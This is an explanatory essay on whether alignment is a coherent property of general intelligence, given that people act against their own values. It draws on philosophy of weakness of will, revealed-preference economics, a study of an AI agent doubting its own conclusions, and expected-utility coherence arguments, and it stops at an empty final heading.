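# Is alignment a coherent property of general intelligence when people often act against their own values?

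## What the question asks

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. Much of it looks ahead to systems with general intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many settings. People already have that ability, or something near it, so their behavior is natural evidence about how intelligence and alignment are related. People often act against their own values, for example by putting off a doctor's appointment they know they need or spending money they had meant to save. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, called humanity "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior" and observed that most work on the risk of misaligned AI assumes smart machines will not behave this way.

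Most of what follows uses one ordinary example. After weighing her health against the pleasure of smoking and the trouble of stopping, a smoker decides to quit, but she lights a cigarette that evening.

From cases like hers some people draw a conclusion about intelligence in general. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. People are general intelligences.
2. People often act against their own values.
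3. So general intelligence does not carry alignment with it.
4. So alignment is not a coherent property of general intelligence.

The fourth step reads like a restatement of the third, but it makes a much stronger claim.

### Are people general intelligences?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires artificial general intelligence to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It justifies this standard by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence".

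Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, suspect that people flatter themselves when they call their own intelligence general. They argue that evolution tuned people for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, may be the greatest chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards, because a program that plays far better is not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of any of these and can handle only a small fraction of possible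 problems.

The first premise does not depend on who is right in this dispute. It requires only that people have a wide range of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues object to the word "general", but they grant that humans can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of remarkable things.

### From the third step to the fourth

The third step holds up well if "carry" means "guarantee", because one clear counterexample is then enough, and the smoker's evening would be one. If "carry" means "make more likely", a list of human failings can't settle the question. That would require comparing more intelligent agents with less intelligent ones.

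A second argument for the same step starts from a definition of intelligence rather than from human failings. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed a long list of psychologists' definitions into an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their formal version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns reward. A high score therefore shows that the agent is good at getting whatever the environment rewards, but not whether that thing is worth getting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the point in his orthogonality thesis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any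 final goal.

The two routes expose different gaps. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an agent has, whereas the smoker fails to act on a goal she already has. Legg and Hutter's definition limits how far this second kind of failure can go, since a creature that failed at everything it attempted would hardly count as intelligent. People easily succeed often enough to qualify, as the smoker would if she ran a hospital.

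The fourth step does not follow. Intelligence does not guarantee alignment, but "aligned" can still make sense when said of intelligent beings, just as "healthy" makes sense when said of tall people even though height does not guarantee health. A more serious problem is that the second premise uses the notion that the conclusion rejects. To say that people act against their own values is to compare their conduct with a standard and find a mismatch. If that comparison made no sense, neither would the premise. Philosophers sometimes adopt a notion to refute it by deriving a contradiction from it, but there is no contradiction here, because the smoker has only fallen short of a standard, as people fall short of honesty.

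The fourth step needs a further premise, probably that people have no definite values for anything to be aligned with. Großmann (2026) comes close to this premise in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, which argues that human values do not provide a single fixed target because they differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems. But Großmann also accepts that alignment can be tested in principle if someone specifies the target in advance, so the objection is to using "aligned" without specifying a target.

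It is also hard to reconcile with the second premise, because a person whose values were wholly indefinite could not act against them. An objector can reasonably hold the mixed view that some of a person's values are definite enough to act against, while others are too vague, or conflict too much, to determine what alignment with them would be. This view seems plausible, and it would mean that only some questions about alignment have answers.

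Other critics make similar-sounding but weaker claims. According to *Bounded Alignment* (2025), the goal of perfect alignment "misunderstands the nature of general intelligence", since a general agent's values would emerge and shift as it learned. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* examines whether robust alignment is compatible with the capacities that general intelligence requires. These doubts concern whether anyone can secure alignment, and they only make sense if one can say what securing it would involve.

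Some of the confusion comes from two meanings of "coherent". A concept is coherent if it makes sense, while an agent is coherent if its preferences or choices are consistent enough for an observer to read them as pursuing one set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein uses "hot mess" to describe agents that lack this consistency. He still applies the word "misaligned" to them, since he says an AI could be misaligned either by narrowly pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no consistent goal at all.

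### A property or a relation?

"A property of general intelligence" suggests something a system has on its own, as a stone has its mass. Philosophers call such a property intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* quotes David Lewis's test, which says that a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties. Being an uncle is extrinsic, because an atom-for-atom copy of an uncle made in a laboratory would have no nieces or nephews.

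Alignment, as AI researchers usually mean it, is like being an uncle. Copy an assistant that does exactly what its user wants, give the copy to somebody who wants the opposite, and the copy is misaligned although nothing inside it has changed. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, accordingly call alignment a binary relation and ask two questions of anyone who uses the word: what is being aligned, and to what? They find three common pairs of answers:

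| What researchers want to align | What they want to align it to |
|---|---|
| An AI system's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions |
| A deployed system in its social setting | An outside moral or social standard |
| Whatever a very capable future system optimises for | Outcomes that do not involve the system taking over |

These standards can conflict. A model that makes fewer factual errors is better aligned by the first standard, but someone worried about takeover may object to its greater competence. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that one must ask for whom a system is aligned, and to what degree.

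A system's alignment target is the standard it is meant to meet. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six candidates: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. The choice matters for the smoker because her behaviour at nine in the evening reveals a preference for the cigarette, even though smoking it is against her interests.

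*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so most current work aims only to make AI behave as intended. That work does not require a theory of the system's inner values, but someone has to define what "intended" means. "Aligned" has no definite meaning until a target is named, just as "taller" has none until we say taller than whom.

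If A(x, y) means "x acts as y wants", then self-alignment is A(x, x). A relation is reflexive if everything bears it to itself, as with "is the same size as". Kulveit, in *The self-unalignment problem*, asks whether alignment is reflexive, and concludes that under most existing accounts of alignment, either people are not aligned with themselves or it is unclear whether they are. A person can fail to be aligned with herself because the relation compares two aspects of her, her conduct and her considered values. A relation can also make sense without being reflexive, as trust does even though people do not always trust themselves.

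Self-alignment is the degree to which an agent's actions match the agent's own considered values. A smoker who lapses once a month after deciding to quit has more of it than one who lapses every hour. Self-alignment is closer to an intrinsic property than other kinds of alignment because the actions and the values belong to the same agent, and a perfect duplicate of either smoker would be just as self-aligned as the original. A general intelligence can therefore have this property to a greater or lesser extent, and human behavior is evidence about how much of it people have.

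### Four standards a person can fail

Complaints about human misalignment tend to mix up several standards. Self-alignment should be measured against a person's considered judgement, such as what a smoker judges best after weighing everything she thinks matters.

Her wellbeing is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. Hedonist theories are based on pleasure and pain, desire theories on whether people get what they want, and objective list theories on goods such as health or friendship that benefit people whether or not they want them. Wellbeing stays fairly close to considered judgement on a desire theory, but the two can differ completely on an objective list theory.

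The common phrase "against their own interests" blurs the difference between harming oneself and acting against one's own judgement. A smoker who knows the risks, has thought about them for years and prefers to go on smoking may damage her interests every day without acting against her judgement. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may accept a real loss of wellbeing and still act as she thinks she should. Statistics on self-harming behaviour are therefore weak support for the second premise until somebody finds out what the people in them thought best. Many acts do go against both interests and judgement, which is probably why the phrase survives. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link although doing so neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

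A person can also act against other people's values. A patient, methodical poisoner might be highly self-aligned. People can also do right by others when they fail to act on their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) discusses a famous example from Mark Twain's novel, in which Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. If Huck had been more self-aligned, he would have done something terrible by turning Jim in.

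This third standard most resembles the usual aim of AI alignment, which is for a system to meet somebody else's standard. The smoker, by contrast, fails to meet her own standard. A general intelligence might serve others faithfully while managing its own affairs badly, or the other way round, so evidence about self-control does not directly show whether an AI will do what people want.

The last standard is the process that produced a person. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people use contraception without feeling they have let themselves down. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* explains that human motives could never have aimed directly at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until quite recently. Some writers on AI treat this mismatch as a warning about what training might do to a machine. But it is poor evidence that people act against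 their own values, since hardly anyone values genetic fitness.

### Which lapses count

Only some mismatches between conduct and judgement are relevant here. The core case is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. "Better judgement" means the person's own view of which option is best overall, whether or not that view is wise. Philosophers have disputed since Plato whether akrasia is possible.

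A person who values her health can smoke a cigarette without acting against her better judgment. She might live in 1920 and have no idea that tobacco is dangerous, or she might mistakenly believe that one last cigarette makes quitting easier. Or a friend she hasn't seen for years might offer her one, and she might decide that sharing the moment matters more tonight than an unbroken record. In that case she is choosing between two things she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a man who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier but thinking the mousse is the better dessert all things considered.

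A change of mind is harder to classify. If by evening the smoker no longer thinks quitting is best, smoking goes against her earlier judgement but not her present one, so it is not akrasia. But the philosopher Richard Holton has argued that weakness of will, in the everyday sense, is the failure to keep a resolution, which is an intention formed to resist temptations the person expects. By that definition, the smoker may be weak-willed even if she has talked herself into believing that next month would be a better time to stop.

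On each of these evenings, an observer sees the same thing, someone smoking after she announced that she was quitting. To count her lapse as support for the second premise, the observer needs to know what she thought best at that moment, and can't tell that from her smoking or from what she announced that morning.

Smoking raises another difficulty, because nicotine is addictive, and an act that a person could not help is compulsion, not akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a dispute over whether addiction is a form of akrasia. Nick Heather regards it as a special kind, in which people consistently act against both their present judgement and their past resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, pointing out that many addicted people make efforts that would normally succeed, and keep taking a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. The smoker is a useful example of akrasia only if she could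 have left the cigarette alone and thought, as she lit it, that she should.

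## Can anyone act against their own values?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody carries on with one course of action while knowing, or even believing, that a better one is available. Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Akrasia*, gives a short version of the argument from another dialogue, the *Meno*: bad things make people miserable, and no one would do what they believe will make them miserable. On this view, if the smoker lights up, she doesn't at that moment think abstaining is better. She lacks knowledge, because she has overestimated a pleasure that is close, much as nearby objects look bigger than distant ones. If Socrates is right, people are often wrong about what is best but never act against their own judgement of it, which undermines the premise that they often act against their own values.

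This is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. In *Socrates on Weakness of Will*, Haslanger describes someone who judges it best to skip the cigarette with her morning coffee and still thinks so as she smokes it.

Aristotle looked for a middle position, and *Freedom and Temptation* notes that he accepted Socrates' doctrine to some degree. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he separates having knowledge from using it. A drunk man still has the knowledge he had when sober, and he may even recite verses he has learned without thinking about what they mean. Strong desire can put people in a similar state. The smoker may know that she shouldn't smoke, and say so, without that knowledge affecting what she does.

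That fits absent-minded lapses well, but it fits less well if she leans out of the window to keep the smoke away from her baby, because then she is plainly using her knowledge that smoke does harm. A defender of Aristotle could reply that she isn't applying it to her own lungs. But if only putting out the cigarette would count as using the knowledge, the argument is circular.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached Socrates' conclusion by a different argument. Hare held that value judgements exist to guide conduct, so they must answer "What shall I do?" Only a command can answer that, so "I ought to put out this cigarette" entails "Let me put out this cigarette". Anyone who sincerely accepts a command to herself, and is able to carry it out now, does so. A smoker who keeps smoking therefore either can't stop or doesn't sincerely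 think she ought to. When she says she ought to stop, she may mean only that most people would say so.

Both kinds of smoker exist, but there seem to be others. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner where there was one for each guest. He did not lose control or snatch at the dish. He wrote that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

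Hare argued that if thinking something best had no necessary connection with doing it, passing over the best option would seem no stranger than passing over the roundest stone on a beach. It does seem stranger, and anyone who denies the connection needs a theory of weakness of will that explains why.

### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson took up this problem in his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" He thought that three principles were all true:

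- **P1.** Someone who wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, will do *a* if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** Someone who judges *a* better than *b* wants to do *a* more than *b*.
- **P3.** People sometimes intentionally do *b* while judging *a* better and believing they are free to do *a*.

By P3, a smoker can judge it better to leave a cigarette alone, believe she is free to do so, and intentionally smoke it. By P2, she wants to leave it alone more than she wants to smoke it. By P1, since she intentionally does one of the two, she leaves it alone, which contradicts the assumption that she smokes it. Socrates and Hare avoid the contradiction by rejecting P3.

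Davidson keeps all three by distinguishing the conditional judgement that *a* is better in light of certain considerations from the unconditional judgement that *a* is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with Hercule Poirot, who may observe that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. A judgement can take into account everything the person thinks relevant and still be conditional. Davidson takes P3 to be about this all-things-considered judgement and P2 to be about the unconditional one, which removes the contradiction.

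On this account the smoker thinks that, given everything, she had better not smoke, but also that, given how pleasant it would be, she had better smoke. As Holton explains it, she then draws her unconditional conclusion from the second thought, which covers only part of what she knows, and acts on that conclusion. She breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to act on all the available relevant reasons, but she hasn't contradicted herself. The pleasure gives her a reason to smoke, but in her own judgment not an adequate reason to smoke rather than abstain. Davidson can therefore answer Hare that the lapse is possible but irrational, which is why it seems odd.

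A person can be irrational in this way even when choosing duty over pleasure. In Davidson's example, a man lying comfortably in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that for once getting up would do more harm than good, but he goes to the bathroom anyway.

Most later writers think Davidson didn't go far enough. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam says he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking all the same. Sam seems to have gone past Poirot's stage and reached the unconditional conclusion that abstaining is better. Davidson's P1 and P2 imply that he wouldn't drink if he had reached it. So if the smoker describes herself as Sam does, Davidson has to conclude that she is mistaken about what she has judged best.

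Alfred Mele rejects the tight link in P2. He holds that how strongly a person desires something can differ from how highly she rates it, for instance when a reward is close at hand. This allows for Sam's case, but it brings back a worry about compulsion. If the craving moves the smoker regardless of what she thinks of it, she may not be acting freely.

This dispute matters less for the argument about alignment than for the theory of action. The second premise requires only that a person can freely act against her own overall assessment, and Davidson and Mele agree that she can.

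### Broken resolutions and unwanted desires

Holton's alternative, that weakness of will is a failure to keep a resolution, needs a qualification, because dropping a plan is often sensible. Someone who resolves to run five miles tomorrow and breaks a leg in the morning isn't weak-willed for staying at home. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition of weakness as "unreasonable revision" of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. Because the revision must be unreasonable, an observer who knew everything about the smoker's psychology, including what she resolved and what she felt at nine o'clock, would still have to decide whether she ought to have held firm.

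Sometimes a person ought not to keep a resolution. In one of Holton's examples, someone vows to drink no water for two days, purely out of curiosity about the experience. Alison McIntyre says that a person who gives in and drinks has failed at managing himself, but that sticking to the plan whatever the consequences would be a far worse failure of reason. She also compares people who break a resolution knowing they shouldn't with people who first persuade themselves that it no longer applies. Only the first group is akratic, so the traditional view counts them as the irrational ones. McIntyre thinks they are usually less irrational than the second group, because they have at least stayed clear-headed about their reasons.

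If weakness of will means breaking a resolution and akrasia means acting against one's best judgement, a person can be strong-willed and akratic at once. Yao (2017) considers such people in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. For example, a smoker might have vowed as a teenager never to let a doctor run her life, and might keep smoking to honour that vow while admitting that she would do better to quit.

Holton offered his account as a description of what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. But Holton and May ran experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and concluded that neither his account nor Mele's was quite right. People seem to apply the phrase based on several factors rather than a single definition.

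In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt looked at a third kind of conflict, between a person's desires and her attitude to them. A second-order desire is a desire about your own desires, such as wanting to want to concentrate on your work (an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout). Frankfurt was mainly interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients, without ever wanting the craving to make her take it.

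Frankfurt compares two addicts who both want the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the second desire to win and is distressed when it loses. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire wins. Both take the drug, and they may look identical from outside, but only the unwilling addict has fallen short of a standard of his own, because the wanton has none. If the smoker wants her desire to quit to win, she resembles the unwilling addict, although he can't resist the drug and the akratic smoker can.

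Gary Watson raised a well-known difficulty for this account. A second-order desire is still a desire, so it is unclear why it should be any more the person's own than the craving is. If the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving came from an advertisement she saw that morning, the wish would not be more her own just because it was about another desire. Watson appealed instead to what people value, which leads back to better judgement.

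### Did she simply prefer to smoke?

An economist might deny that people act against their own values, because economists commonly infer what people prefer from what they choose, a method known as revealed preference. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) applies this method to addiction and mental illness. Consumer theory explains behaviour by preferences, which are what people want, and constraints, which limit what they can do. Caplan argues that flu tightens a person's constraints, whereas alcoholism is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other goods, including a career or a stable family. On this view, alcoholics may express regret because it is a very effective way to deflect blame and punishment.

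Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test for doubtful cases. If pointing a gun at a drinker makes him stop, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. Much weaker incentives often work too. Caplan cites studies in which consumption of hard drugs responds strongly to price, and others in which many heavy users stopped in exchange for a moderate payment. The smoker would surely put down her cigarette at gunpoint, so by this test she preferred to smoke.

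The test is reasonable for detecting compulsion, but it cannot distinguish an akratic smoker from one with no regrets. Akratic acts are free by definition, so both smokers would put down the cigarette. To conclude that the akratic smoker thought smoking was the better choice, Caplan would need something like Davidson's P1 and P2, which connect free action to wanting and wanting to judging. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, a later reply to a critic, Caplan insists that anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether the smoker, who did want the cigarette, also judged it best to smoke it.

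The psychiatrist Scott Alexander thinks Caplan's test counts too many things as preferences. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, Alexander (2020) recalls having shingles, which made him itch so badly that he scratched constantly. He would have stopped at gunpoint, so Caplan's test would classify his illness as a new preference for scratching.

Alexander divides preferences into goals, which a person endorses, and urges, which she would rather not have. In one of his examples, a woman's goal of attending her child's wedding has a strength of 100, but a migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room, so she stays. If someone threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death would add 9,999 to the side of going, and she would go. But the fact that she would go under threat doesn't show that she endorsed staying in her room without one.

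But if people always act on the larger number, as his arithmetic implies, it is hard to see how the smoker could have left the cigarette alone that evening, and her lapse begins to look like compulsion after all. *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (Sripada, 2022) abandons the idea that people always act on their strongest desire. In its model, people have goals and also spontaneous impulses, which lead to action unless they suppress them. Suppressing any single impulse is usually easy, but the effort is unpleasant and ties up mental capacities that people need for planning and solving problems. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have to do it hundreds of times a day for months on end. Threatening someone with a gun tests whether they can resist one urge on one occasion, but the difficulty comes from having to resist so many. By the same reasoning,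 a smoker might resist thirty manageable cravings in a day and give in to the next.

Sripada also asks why people who supposedly prefer their condition spend months in treatment for it. Suppose a woman with attention-deficit disorder says she wants to be organised, and Caplan replies that she really prefers distraction and attends the clinic only to placate other people. Then their disapproval is one of the drawbacks of being distracted. If she prefers distraction despite that disapproval, she has no reason to attend the clinic, and if she doesn't, she should simply stop being distracted. Treatment is also behaviour, so someone who trusts actions over words can't treat a smoker's cigarettes as evidence of what she prefers and ignore her nicotine patches. A defender of revealed preference could say that the smoker prefers different things at different hours, which is one way to describe present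 bias, but then her choices no longer reveal a single preference that she has satisfied.

Caplan is more convincing when he says that wishing for different preferences doesn't make a person ill. He suspects that most gay teenagers would take a pill to remove their attraction to the same sex, and asks whether that would show they were sick. Alexander concedes that such cases are awkward for his own view. But they don't show that nobody acts against their own judgement, because a smoker's lapse can be a failure by the smoker's own standard without being a symptom of illness.

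Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides judging conduct by different standards. Caplan finds no failure in the smoker's evening because he infers what she wanted from what she chose, so no choice of hers could go against her wants. Anyone who says she failed is using a different standard, such as her judgement or her resolution, and needs to explain why that standard should count.

### When the judgement is wrong

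A person's better judgement may leave out relevant considerations, even though the obvious reason to use it is that it takes in everything she thinks relevant. Huckleberry Finn's judgement that he should turn in Jim rested mainly on the property rights of Miss Watson, who claimed to own Jim, and gave no weight to the friendship between Huck and Jim. McIntyre uses this case to argue that someone who acts against her better judgement can be doing what she has most reason to do, without believing it.

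Nomy Arpaly's main example is Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. Over the years she becomes restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to persevere. Her talents don't suit chemistry, and the students who thrive in the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. Arpaly says that Emily acts rationally, although Emily herself can't see why. Her feelings were a response to good evidence that she overlooked when she judged that she ought to stay, and that judgment, in Arpaly's words, "is just another belief".

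Traditionalists reply that Emily still reasoned badly, because disregarding one's own conclusion about what one has most reason to do is a faulty procedure, however well things turn out. Both sides can be right, since traditionalists are assessing Emily's procedure, which was poor, while Arpaly is assessing her action, which was well supported. Arpaly would add that acting on her conclusion would have kept Emily in chemistry.

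The smoker is not usually in Emily's position, because the case against smoking is strong and the smoker has already considered it. But she could be if she decided to quit in the week her father was dying and dismissed her reluctance as an excuse. Withdrawal might make her too short-tempered to sit with him, and her reluctance might be a response to that. If she then smoked against her judgement, she would be less self-aligned than if she had held out, but she might also have served her deeper concerns better. Greater self-alignment is therefore an improvement only to the extent that the judgement is worth following.

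### An AI agent that doubts its own conclusion

Beliefs can conflict with judgement in a similar way. Epistemic akrasia is believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks what an AI system should do in that condition. This question is about belief, not about whether language models act on the values they state.

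In Agolli's example, an agent examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A second system with an excellent record of catching mistakes warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. It finds no specific error, and this time the warning is misleading. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the function is vulnerable. Agolli uses "believes" to mean that the agent relies on the conclusion as a premise in further work. The adverse assessment affects how the agent reports the conclusion and whether it asks for checks.

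A designer might install a veto, so that the agent drops any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. If the agent can't tell good warnings from bad ones, and most are good, this is the best policy available. Agolli's argument is that the agent as a whole may be able to tell them apart even when its self-assessment can't. It depends on separating three kinds of information:

- information the system contains, which someone could in principle recover by examining its internal states;
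- information the system uses in deciding which conclusions to keep;
- information available to its self-assessment.

There is some evidence that what a language model says about its answers can differ from what its internal states indicate. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a classifier to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its own answer was true and 0.5 for chance. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal confidence in an answer predicted whether it would abandon the answer when given contrary advice.

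Agolli then works through an invented set of 1,000 conclusions, each of which has drawn a warning. The reasoning is defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping a defective one loses a point, and dropping a conclusion scores nothing. The agent has an internal signal present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones. It can't use this signal when assessing itself, and relies on a separate, weaker check.

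| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything that draws a warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion when the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| The same, with a veto for the self-assessment | 38 | 1 | 37 |

The veto lowers the score even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep. This happens in 101 cases, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. Its mistakes are concentrated in these disagreements because the signal is present mostly when the reasoning is sound. The self-assessment's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should follow it.

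Agolli's own numbers show only that such an agent is possible. The experiments on real models concern whether answers are correct, but the argument depends on a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and Agolli says that no study has measured one. No one has shown, either, that such a signal guides how a model responds to a credible warning while being inaccessible to the model's self-assessment.

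Another obvious remedy is to train the agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but this can make either one worse. The agent may learn to abandon sound conclusions whenever they conflict with its self-assessment, or the self-assessment may come to match whatever the agent already believes, which Agolli calls an echo. An echo would do serious harm in a second example, where an agent decides that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The self-assessment correctly conflicts with this conclusion, and training it to agree would remove the only part of the system that detected the mistake. The conflict looks the same in both examples but needs opposite repairs, so a reward for agreement can't identify the right one.

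Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should trigger a check of the conclusion but not automatically force its withdrawal. In the invented example, 44 of the 101 disputed conclusions are defective, compared with one in 39 of the undisputed ones the agent keeps, so the disputed conclusions are the ones worth checking. The self-assessment should not overrule a conclusion without evidence that it is more reliable when the two disagree.

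The same test works for people. Emily's feelings conflicted with her judgement for years, and how she was doing in chemistry supported her feelings. For the smoker, the test applies to the evenings when she wanted a cigarette but thought she shouldn't have one. Her cough is better evidence of whether her desire or her judgement was right than her regret the next morning, which is weak evidence because it largely repeats that judgement.

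## Does intelligence require consistent goals?

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to be less divided than the smoker. They reason that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a capable enough mind will lose them, either by correcting itself or because its makers discard wasteful systems. If they are right, acting against one's own values is a feature of middling intelligence, and we can learn little from it about more intelligent minds. The argument usually relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

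### What the theorem proves

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, so a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. Write A ≻ B if an agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B. The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. In the version that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out, there are four axioms:

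- **Completeness.** For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can rank any two lotteries, and a tie counts as a ranking.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. The agent will give up the middling option for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a poor enough chance.
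- **Independence.** If A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both sides leaves the preference alone.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome ω a number, such that for any lotteries L and M

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Here L(ω) is the probability that L assigns to ω. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by probability. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that u is unique except that au + b works equally well for any positive a, so its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Conversely, an agent who breaks any of the axioms has no such function.

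For example, the smoker might like quitting best, cutting down to one cigarette a day next, and carrying on as before least. We can give quitting a utility of 1 and carrying on a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between cutting down for certain and a treatment that has a 70% chance of making her quit and otherwise has no effect, then cutting down has a utility of 0.7. She must then prefer cutting down over a treatment with a 60% chance of making her quit, or she breaks an axiom.

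The axioms don't limit what she wants. She also doesn't have to calculate anything, because the theorem is only about whether her choices look as if she were maximising.

### Paying to go in circles

The usual argument that breaking the axioms is harmful is the money pump, since the theorem itself doesn't show this. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean who offers contracts A, B and C to an academic who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, which she prefers. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

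If she knew that exactly these three offers were coming, she could keep this dean from exploiting her. She would foresee that if she accepted B, she would then pay to swap it for A. Since she prefers C to A, she would stop at C. Philosophers therefore have to design money pumps that work even on agents who know every offer in advance.

### A preference that flips overnight

The smoker's problem is usually that her preferences change as the cigarette gets closer, though they needn't be circular at any one moment. Suppose smoking gives her 6 units of pleasure in the evening and 10 units of harm the next day, and she halves the weight of anything that isn't immediate.

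| When she compares them | Pleasure | Harm | What she favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 3 | 5 | Abstaining |
| At the moment of lighting up | 6 | 5 | Smoking |

Economists call this pattern present bias. How common it is among real people is a matter for experiments.

The reversal comes from treating the present as special, not just from caring less about the future. If she halved the value of a thing for each day of delay, then on the day before she would count the pleasure as 3 and the harm as 2.5. She would favour smoking then as well, so her preference would be short-sighted but would stay the same on both days.

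A smoker who plans each night not to smoke the next evening, then changes her mind when evening comes, could lose money to her friends. She would pay a friend half a unit to take her cigarettes away, then another half the next evening to get them back, unless she foresaw this and made the friend promise not to sell. Her preferences on each day can still satisfy all the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the axioms only constrain an agent's preferences at one time. So an agent could be coherent in the theorem's sense at every moment and still undo each evening what it had planned the night before.

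The arithmetic also doesn't show whether she is acting against her own judgment or has changed her mind, because the 6 could measure how good she thinks the cigarette is or only how strongly she craves it.

### Preferences with gaps

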